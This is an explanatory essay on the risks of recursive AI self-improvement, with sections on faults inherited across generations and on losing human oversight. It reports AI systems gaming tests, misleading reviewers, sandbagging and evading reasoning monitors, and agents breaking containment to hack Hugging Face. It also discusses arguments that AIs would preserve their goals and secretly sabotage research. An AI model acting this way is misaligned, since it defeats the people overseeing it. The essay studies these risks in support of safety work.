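The grader rewarded only passing the tests, so it did not directly select for deception or sabotage, which apparently developed as a side effect of learning to cheat. A developer who finds such a flaw therefore has to fix the grader and also check the model trained with it, which may have changed in ways unrelated to programming. If that model has already written data or code for its successor, the successor needs checking too.

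This experiment followed one model through one course of training and did not test what happens when the cheating model builds another model. A deceptive model could plausibly produce a deceptive successor, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model may pass traits to its successor through the data it produces, even if developers remove anything suspicious from that data. They called this effect subliminal learning.

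*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which experimenters tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although the teacher's answers it was trained on contained only numbers.

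*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) warns that a student could inherit misaligned behaviour from data that contain no misaligned output. Traits also pass from teacher to student when the teacher produces computer code or written reasoning, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). AI systems already produce both in large amounts for training other AI systems.

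How much this matters for real successors is disputed. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained the student with LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers. The effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions in the prompt. In one test, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions matched those used in training, but in 12.9% when the experimenters left them out. The untrained model named the wolf 8.9% of the time.

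This channel may be weak if companies train all of a successor model's weights, as they normally do in large training runs. But Cloud's team also found the effect in OpenAI models that they trained through the company's service. OpenAI does not publish how that service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether those results fit the explanation.

The effect is also strongest when teacher and student started as the same model, so it poses a greater risk to a chain of modified copies than to one in which every successor is trained from scratch. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

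All of this concerns a single step from teacher to student, but Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained three copies of a small open model to prefer owls. Each copy wrote 30,000 number sequences, and those containing only digits and punctuation became the training data for the next generation, which then repeated the process.

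The three original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation, then more slowly to 21.1% after ten. The untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the trait had faded but not disappeared.

The models' internal activity was less reassuring. Vo and colleagues measured how far each model's activity had moved in the same direction as the teachers' had, and after ten generations this signal was still at about 57% of its original strength. When they removed the standing instructions from the prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but the signal remained. They also made the untreated model mention owls by adding to its activity the difference between a tenth-generation model's activity and its own. A developer who had tested only the behaviour, and only without those instructions, would have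 concluded that the trait was gone.

The experiment tested only one harmless trait in one small model, trained with LoRA. The researchers picked two of the three teachers because so many of their sequences passed the filter, which makes inheritance more likely. The trait disappeared in a separate chain whose teacher answered mostly in words. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the trait would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

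The owl experiment is an imperfect guide to self-improvement for two reasons. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, whereas a self-improving system might keep modifying the same one. There was also no selection, because a preference for owls gave a model no advantage, whereas selection would favour a shortcut that raises scores. In related work that Vo and colleagues summarise, Roe and colleagues (2026) followed seven traits through repeated training, and these mostly faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. This is some evidence against the idea that any small quirk will grow from one generation to the next.

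Most experiments in this field show that one round of change can damage a system or pass on a trait. Nobody has yet tested whether goals drift over many generations of increasingly capable systems.

### Small faults over many generations

People worry about long chains of successors because a failure rate that a developer might accept for one generation can make a failure likely over many. Suppose each generation has a 0.99 probability of keeping its intended goals, independent of the others. The probability that all of them do is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 82%, after 20 generations and 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or 61%, after 50. It falls to about 50% after 69 generations.

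This assumes that a single failure ruins the chain for good. But people can find faults and repair them. Let f be the chance that a sound version produces a faulty successor, and q the chance that the successor of a faulty version is sound again. If x is the probability that the current version is faulty, the probability for the next one is

x′ = x · (1 − q) + (1 − x) · f

The first term covers faults that nobody repaired and the second covers new ones. In the long run x settles at

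f / (f + q)

If f is 1% and q is 20%, this is 0.01/0.21, so about 5% of versions are faulty. If q is also 1%, half are faulty. The table shows how quickly a chain that starts out sound approaches these levels when f is 1%.

| Repair rate per generation | Chance of a fault after 20 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 11.8% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
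| 1% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 50% |
| None | 18.2% | 39.5% | 100% |

Repair matters at least as much as prevention. If each generation has a 20% chance of repairing a fault, the fault lasts five generations on average, compared with 100 if the chance is 1%. Even five generations would take over a year if each took three months, and the faulty systems would be helping to design their successors during that time.

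The 1% fault rate is invented, and the results depend heavily on it. With no repair and a fault rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a fault is 95%. With a fault rate of 5%, it is below 8%. Nobody has measured the rate for real successors, and it might change between generations. It could fall if better systems were also better at checking their successors, or rise if the changes between versions grew larger.

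The assumption that failures are independent is also questionable, because each generation is likely to use much the same training methods and evaluator. Suppose the shared method is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in 2% of generations. The average failure rate is still 1%, but this dependence raises the chance of 50 sound generations without repair from 61% to 68%. However, the developer does not know which method it has, and with the flawed one the chance is only 36%.

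The most doubtful assumption is that every fault is equally easy to repair. Developers will fix a crashing successor within a day, but they may never fix one that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. An average repair rate of 20% could therefore hide a rate near zero for the faults that matter most. The formula also treats each version as either faulty or sound, whereas the repairs that Shao and colleagues tried restored only part of what had been lost. If a faulty system helps decide which successors are acceptable, q may depend on the fault itself.

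### Whether a system would want to improve itself

The argument so far does not depend on the system's goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems would have certain tendencies, which he called drives, whatever goal their designers had given them, unless something specifically counteracted those tendencies. A system whose goal is to prove theorems would prove more of them if it were better at mathematics, so it has a reason to improve itself. It would prove none if somebody switched it off or changed its goal to composing music, so it has a reason to prevent both. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal.

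An agent has reason to protect its goals because it evaluates any change to them by the goals it has now. For example, a pacifist would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, even though he would be content with his new wishes once he had taken it.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, but not necessarily in ways people would like. A system might correct everything that gets in the way of its goals but leave the goals unchanged, including any that its developers regard as the main flaw.

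The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives some support to Omohundro's argument. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote an investigation of the break-in for METR and Redwood Research, said on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, not because they had a particular use for it. The agents seem to have pursued resources and abilities as means to other ends. The incident is weaker evidence about whether a system would defend its goals against change.

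Omohundro's two drives can also conflict, because a change that makes a system more capable might alter its goals. The Gödel machine avoids this by changing itself only after it finds a proof that the change serves its current goals, but no such proof is available for systems based on neural networks.

### Whether it would be afraid to

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) builds on this conflict. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts the usual reasons why people should fear a more capable AI system whose goals differ from theirs, and points out that an AI system has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor.

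Salib argues that a system couldn't simply give its successor its own goals, because what a system learns to value in training is often different from what the training rewarded. For example, a system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, because bending metal usually earned the reward. If it then trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might find that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would be an improvement by the original measure, but the first system would see it as a rival that wastes metal.

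Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to open chests in a simple game. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys, so the system did well by collecting every key it saw. When the researchers then put it in a game with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless, because it had learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

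A system can't copy its learned goals directly into a successor, because they are spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read. In a forum version of the argument, Salib doubts that a system could stop improving itself just before its goals began to change, unless it had already learned to read its own weights. Once the goals had changed, the new version would try to keep them.

Whether a system chooses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. If it can align successors first, that risk is gone and it improves itself as fast as it can. If it recognises the risk first, it waits. Salib thinks that recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, since most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody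 has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if the AI systems have any influence over it. That would give people time to solve alignment first.

He also considers that he may have the order wrong. He argues that it would be good news if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, because people would probably solve alignment soon too. He assumes, however, that people would then bother to use the solution.

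The argument is a useful correction to the idea that every capable system must race to improve itself, but it has several weaknesses. Many improvements carry little risk to a system's goals. A system could get faster chips, write better tools, or, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, change the code around a model whose weights stay fixed. Salib accepts that better hardware would be fairly low-risk, though he thinks even a large increase in speed might change what a system values.

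A system that fears its successor may also decide that building one is worth the risk. Suppose it expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal by itself, 10 through a successor that shares the goal, and none through a successor that does not. Building the successor is a good bet if the chance that it shares the goal is above 10%. If the system expects its developer to replace it in a few months anyway, it would achieve even less by waiting, so it would accept worse odds. People have recognised the danger of advanced AI for decades and are still building it. Salib blames competition for this and thinks that AI systems could cooperate better, for instance by showing each other their code, which may be true but is speculation about systems that do not exist.

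The largest gap is that an AI system usually doesn't decide whether to build a successor. At present developers decide, and they tell their AI systems to do the work. The system's preferences then matter only if it refuses or secretly does the job badly. An open refusal would not last long, because the developer would retrain the system or choose a more willing version. Selection would therefore favour systems that help with AI research, whether or not they understand the danger.

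Salib noted that GPT-4 could already explain the risk that one AI system poses to another. Since then, newer models have taken over a growing share of AI research because companies asked them to. This does not refute his argument, since these models may not have stable goals that they would want to protect, but it means that developers can't rely on a system's caution to slow the process.

Secret resistance is more worrying. Salib suggests that AI systems might delay human research by corrupting data, adding bugs and producing misleading results, and that this could save people from building a superintelligence. But a system able to do that unnoticed could also corrupt the research meant to make its successors safe, and in either case its developers would have lost control of the work.

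Omohundro and Salib agree that a capable system with firm goals would try to keep them. If they are right, the most dangerous point is when a misaligned system learns how to align its successors with itself. In Salib's account, the system then stops being afraid to improve itself and starts doing so without limit. The owl preference faded over ten generations partly because no model was trying to preserve it. A system trying to preserve a fault could hold the repair rate close to zero, so people would have to find the fault before that system began work on its successor.

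## How people could lose oversight of the process

People can remove an inherited fault only if they notice it, and they are likely to notice fewer faults as AI systems take over more of the research. People can lose oversight this way without anyone deciding to give it up.

### How oversight weakens

When people do AI research, several of them usually see each decision. One researcher picks an experiment, a colleague reads the code, and a group argues about the result. If agents take over this work and send the researcher a summary of fifty experiments every morning, nobody sees the many small choices behind the summary, such as which odd results the agents dismissed as errors. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can understand and to leave less time for reviewing them, because the work moves faster and competition discourages waiting. The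 typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so each line gets an eighth of the attention unless people spend more time on review.

Chan and colleagues warn that people who are less involved in the research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Researchers often recognise a bad training run because they have made the same mistakes themselves, and new staff who have only read summaries won't have that experience. A company could take work back from its agents in a day, but its staff would need much longer to rebuild their skills.

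The research becomes harder for people to follow as AI systems improve. According to Toner and colleagues, researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. A system that is better at research than its supervisors will make choices that look wrong to them but turn out to be right. After this happens enough times, the supervisors will start to see overruling the system as a mistake.

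Human approval of a new AI system can become a formality. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail after an opaque AI tool has labelled the person "high-risk", and asks whether the judge will ever go against the label. He argues that if experienced judges defer to a fairly simple tool in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to push back when a superhuman AI makes the case for an even more capable one.

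Conitzer gives no figures on how often judges defer, so his comparison illustrates the worry but does not prove it. Someone approving a successor AI system could be in a worse position than the judge, who can at least read the case file and question the defendant. The approver might have only evidence that AI systems gathered and summarised. Refusing would also cause an immediate delay, while the harm from a wrong approval might not appear until several generations of systems later.

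People can keep oversight without reading everything, just as auditors do not read every invoice. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes and people carefully check a random 100. If 5% of the changes contain the same flaw, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only one change is harmful, the chance of finding it is 1%. Random checks therefore catch common faults but usually miss rare ones, and a system that was hiding harmful changes would make them rarely. AI systems could check all 10,000 changes, but Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to use them reliably for oversight.

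### Having AI systems do the alignment research

The main proposed remedy is to have AI systems work out how to keep their successors safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a plan of this kind before criticising it. The plan depends on four claims:

1. People can confirm that the first research agent is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.
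2. An agent can do the research needed to align its successor, as long as the successor is only slightly more capable.
3. This research produces an accurate estimate of the chance that the successor is scheming.
4. The developer puts the successor to work, including on the next round of research, only if that chance is low.

If all four claims hold, developers can progress step by step to systems far more capable than people, with good evidence at every step. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, which establishes every case by proving the first and showing that each case implies the next.

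The best evidence that agents can do the research comes from Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which agents tried to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, describe it in a short paper, and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

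A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety tests whose questions the agents never saw. A method got zero overall unless it improved its score on every test. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on an extra test whose existence was hidden from the agents. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals. They also reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

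For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents off with a human idea did not improve their results. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

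A smaller experiment came closer to self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. However, that early version had already had some safety training, and Sonnet 5 was working to raise the early version's audit score, whereas the main experiments had used the audit as an independent check.

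Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from cheating. The reviewer and the model that confirmed suspected cheating were also Claude Opus 4.8, so the count could miss cheating that this model does not recognise.

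Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure. They did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. If a failure is new or very rare, the agents may have no test to work on. Other failures may appear only when a system works for days at a time, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, because feedback on ability is easier to get.

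### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that the research would produce an accurate estimate of the danger. They argue that even if no agent is scheming and the agents find promising solutions, a developer could end up with a persuasive safety assessment that is badly wrong.

Some tasks have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem, while others need judgement. People are reliable at some judgements, such as whether a photograph contains a bus. They are much less reliable at judging whether an experiment on a small model is useful evidence about a far more capable successor. Alignment research involves a lot of this second kind of judgement, because nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and decide how much they can infer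 from it.

Human scientists make such errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the same chance to learn from mistakes, because one overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system.

They also expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might leave a file named "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it, which would reveal the test. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to review, and their arguments may eventually become too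 strange for people to follow.

AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. They accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they are concerned about harder work, where there is no simple way to check the answer.

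Even correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a successor is not scheming. To put invented numbers on this, suppose a developer starts with a 50% chance that the successor is scheming, and each favourable paper is twice as likely to appear if it is not. If the papers are independent, they reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But suppose they all depend on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers reveal nothing, the chance of scheming is

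0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Agents that share the same weights and training are especially likely to share such assumptions.

In reply to this criticism, Chen and colleagues say their agents' work is comparatively safe to automate because methods are judged by tests chosen in advance rather than by anyone's general impression. This is a good answer for the ten failures they studied, but it doesn't cover whether those tests are the right ones or whether passing them makes a successor safe. People still decide both questions, though Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design the tests eventually. A flaw in a test would then affect all the research that relied on it.

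Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to train agents in this kind of judgement. One is to train them on related tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over, though developers would need a way to tell whether it had. The other is to break a hard question into parts that people can judge. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides until they reach a single point of dispute that a person can check. Some of the parts may still be too hard to judge, and no existing method properly handles pieces of evidence that share assumptions. The paper presents these as open research problems, and its criticism would be much weaker if someone solved them.

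Conitzer's "Hail Mary" remark is about full automation, where everything would depend on the last system people build. He considers one exception, in which that system consults faithful simulations of humans. But nobody can make such simulations, and a less faithful one would be only the AI's own model of what people want, which might be wrong in the same way as the rest of the system.

Supporters of automating alignment research can reply that they would hand the work over gradually and keep people involved as long as those people had something to contribute. This avoids relying entirely on one early system, provided people can still tell when something is wrong. Conitzer accepts that an automated alignment process would be better than nothing if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway. His impression is that the people most enthusiastic about automated alignment research do not feel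 at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Chan and colleagues, and each was supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents set up an unauthorised message board, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were mainly looking for solutions to their test problems, and nobody had told them to attack another company. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

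Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The first message on the agents' message board appeared on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their staff repaired the affected system, incidentally wiping the board, and restarted the tests. The agents rebuilt the board within days and went on to attack Hugging Face.

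Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in July might not have done as well, since the company has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

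The incident is good evidence that people can overlook what their systems are doing, but weaker evidence that they could no longer understand the work. Investigators later reconstructed much of what happened from the agents' messages and written reasoning, some of which was easy to understand. One agent wrote that it should not harm a real company's systems without authorisation, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

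OpenAI described the break-in as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Outsiders have checked only part of its account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the May warnings and the week before OpenAI's own alarm. METR has since called for independent researchers to conduct or review investigations of the most serious incidents. It had already documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

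The agents were trying to pass security tests, not to build or improve a successor, so this was not recursive self-improvement. But the incident shows how a company with skilled staff and working monitors lost track of agents on its own research systems, where successors would also be built.

Besides pausing some training, OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is an improvement because uncertainty now leads to a pause instead of letting the agents continue.

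### Reasoning that is harder to read

These monitors rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. If a model writes that it is about to cheat, a monitor can catch it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper describing this safeguard as valuable but "fragile". On 3 September 2026, eight days after publishing its account of the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

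OpenAI's technical report on Astra calls the model's decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability here means how far the chain of thought contains information that would reveal misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors detecting it when researchers pushed it to evade them. It could also carry out some sabotage tasks undetected. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how well a model can control its own chain of thought, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with more control can more easily leave things out of its chain of thought, which makes it harder to monitor.

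OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That is a fair point, but it does not explain the whole decline. According to the technical report, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, monitorability also fell in the company's standard evaluations, which include tests without such pressure.

OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra may well behave better, but if the flags depended on its written reasoning, some of the drop could have come from reasoning that revealed less. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text. The company concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning,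 and that people need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its chain of thought.

OpenAI's Astra model uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so let it do more of its work without writing anything down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

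If AI researchers became this opaque, people could still inspect their code and test the successors they built. But people would lose much of the evidence about the researchers' reasons for their choices, which often distinguish an honest mistake from sabotage.

### From lost oversight to lost control

People lose oversight of a system when they no longer know what it is doing, and they lose control when they cannot stop or correct it even after finding out. In July, OpenAI lost oversight of its agents for weeks, but it began shutting down the tests on the day its alarm went off and later locked away the weights of the main model involved.

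Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure either, and that a widening gap does not by itself mean that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may still have enough margin.

Developers could lose control through misalignment only if a system had aims that conflicted with theirs and lasted beyond a single task. The July agents broke rules to get test answers, and some then sought access that might be useful later. This behaviour was misaligned, but it does not show that the agents had a lasting aim of escaping human control.

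The system would then have to protect those aims. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could "poison" the development of its successors or get past the barriers meant to contain it. The July agents got past such barriers but did not plant goals in a successor. Deliberate poisoning by a misaligned system remains conjecture, though experiments have shown that faults can pass between models by accident.

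Next, attempts to stop the system would have to fail. Chan and colleagues imagine more capable systems running outside their developers' computers, in networks that are hard to shut down. This is also conjecture, and it would require the system to obtain computing power and keep it while people tried to take it away.

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. A company might hand over so many decisions that it could no longer do the research without its agents, and then keep them running because stopping would ruin the company. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not a permanent loss of human influence, since people may still be able to replace the systems or reverse the arrangement. The loss would become permanent only if people had no realistic way to do either, and no evidence from 2026 shows that happening.

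## Harms from speed and unequal power

Self-improvement could still do great harm even if developers solved these problems and every successor kept its intended goals and stopped when told to. An obedient system carries out bad orders as well as good ones, and the rest of the world has to cope with its output as fast as it arrives.

### Living at ten times the pace

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach ten times today's pace after full automation. At that pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, and five years' worth would happen during a six-month safety review. By the end of the review, the system being reviewed would be as outdated as a language model from 2021 is now.

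A six-month analysis sets a project back much less if it is done before self-improvement starts. While progress continues at today's pace, a system falls only six months out of date in that time.

To show how a faster pace of change would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast while people still think and talk at their normal speed. The effect is like living through the century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that those involved would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

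This thought experiment is about technology in general, whereas the tenfold figure is for AI software. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI would bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that this would take about 10,000 times as much research effort, and that AI research capability could grow at least ten-billion-fold in the decade after AI systems match human researchers. That growth would far exceed what is needed, but it depends on steep trends lasting another decade and on extra thinking making up for slow experiments.

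Anthropic thinks the slow parts of the world would still set the pace of most people's lives. It cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. More intelligence cannot show what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed, and it cannot bring an election forward. This is a good reason to doubt that daily life would change ten times as fast. It offers less reassurance about the dangers, because people would need elections, courts and regulators to respond to them, and these are among the slow parts.

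### Threats that outrun defences

Speed is most dangerous where AI helps attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues contrast computer security with biology. In computer security, both sides work mostly with software, so AI systems could find flaws and write fixes at a similar rate. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to each person.

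In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs ten months to produce a new virus, eight to design it and two to make it. Defenders need 20 months to vaccinate a population, two to design the vaccine and 18 for trials, manufacture and injections. If AI makes design ten times faster, the attacker needs 2.8 months and the defenders 18.2. The defenders are slightly faster, but the attacker can now produce six viruses in the time they take to vaccinate against one, up from two.

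The argument assumes that AI becomes good enough at biology to design such a virus, that someone who wants to do harm can use it, that design is attackers' main obstacle, and that defenders wait until the virus appears. The assumption about design is the weakest, because an attacker also has to grow and test the virus, which takes laboratory skill and time. If design took only two of the attacker's ten months, AI would cut the total to 8.2 months, and the balance between attacker and defender would hardly change.

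Defenders can start preparing now. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that would help against viruses nobody has designed yet, including germ-killing ultraviolet light in indoor spaces, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens. Chan and colleagues warn that physical safeguards can take years to establish, so governments would have to begin well before any acceleration.

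Even in computer security, defenders may not keep up. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that defenders now find it harder to repair flaws than to find them. A hospital that cannot interrupt its systems to install a repair stays exposed, even if an AI system wrote the repair quickly. The risk also depends heavily on which abilities AI systems gain first. Chan and colleagues worry that models with dangerous biological skills could appear before adequate safeguards against misuse.

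### Fewer chances to learn from weaker systems

People have learned much of what they know about AI's dangers from systems too weak to do lasting damage. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, led OpenAI to monitor its most capable models more widely. OpenAI published its account of the break-in 37 days after linking its agents to it. If AI advanced ten times faster than it does today, it would make about a year's worth of progress at the current pace in that time.

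Ord worries that larger jumps between models would remove such chances to learn. He also expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, which includes safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening.

His argument about learning assumes that faster progress brings bigger jumps, that weaker systems show milder forms of the faults of stronger ones, and that people act on what they learn. The second assumption is the least certain. If some kinds of deception appear only in systems capable enough to succeed at them, studying more of the weaker models would not reveal them. But a developer that believes this has even less reason to expect a much stronger model to behave well.

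Developers can partly control the size of the jumps, since they can stop to study an intermediate version. Ord mentions monthly limits on gains in ability and enforced pauses at set levels. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could also speed up safety research and help society adapt, for example by helping people with opposing views find common ground. If safety research accelerated as much as other AI research, much of the imbalance that concerns Ord would disappear.

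### How a short lead grows

Acceleration can also widen the gap between the developer with the best systems and everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how with two economies that follow the same path, one of them a single unit of time ahead. If an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power t<sup>n</sup>, the leader is larger by a factor of

e^((t+1)<sup>n</sup> − t<sup>n</sup>)

The leader's lead in time is the same throughout. With n equal to 1, growth is exponential and the leader stays about 2.7 times as large as the follower. With n equal to 2, growth is faster than exponential, and the leader is about 20 times as large at time 1 and 150 times as large at time 2.

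For the same reason, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal between AI companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after full automation. A company four months ahead of a rival would then have a lead that the paper compares to the gap between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a 2019 model. Davidson also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the two papers' similar figures are not independent.

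Such a lead can bring lasting power only if progress keeps accelerating for long enough, followers cannot copy the leader, and the leader gains something that outlasts its advantage.

Followers have copied the leaders quickly so far. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Davidson and colleagues note that a list of the costliest models to train included four organisations between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty afterwards. They still expect fewer competitors, because costs at the frontier are rising and one company's research may pull ahead. A company could also keep its strongest models to itself, which would leave followers with less to copy. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

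A shortage of chips could slow the leading AI company. In Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Helen Toner points out that AI companies have to divide their computing power between paying customers, training and research. Strong customer demand leaves less for research in the short term. A company that valued its lead above its revenue could turn customers away, though its investors might object.

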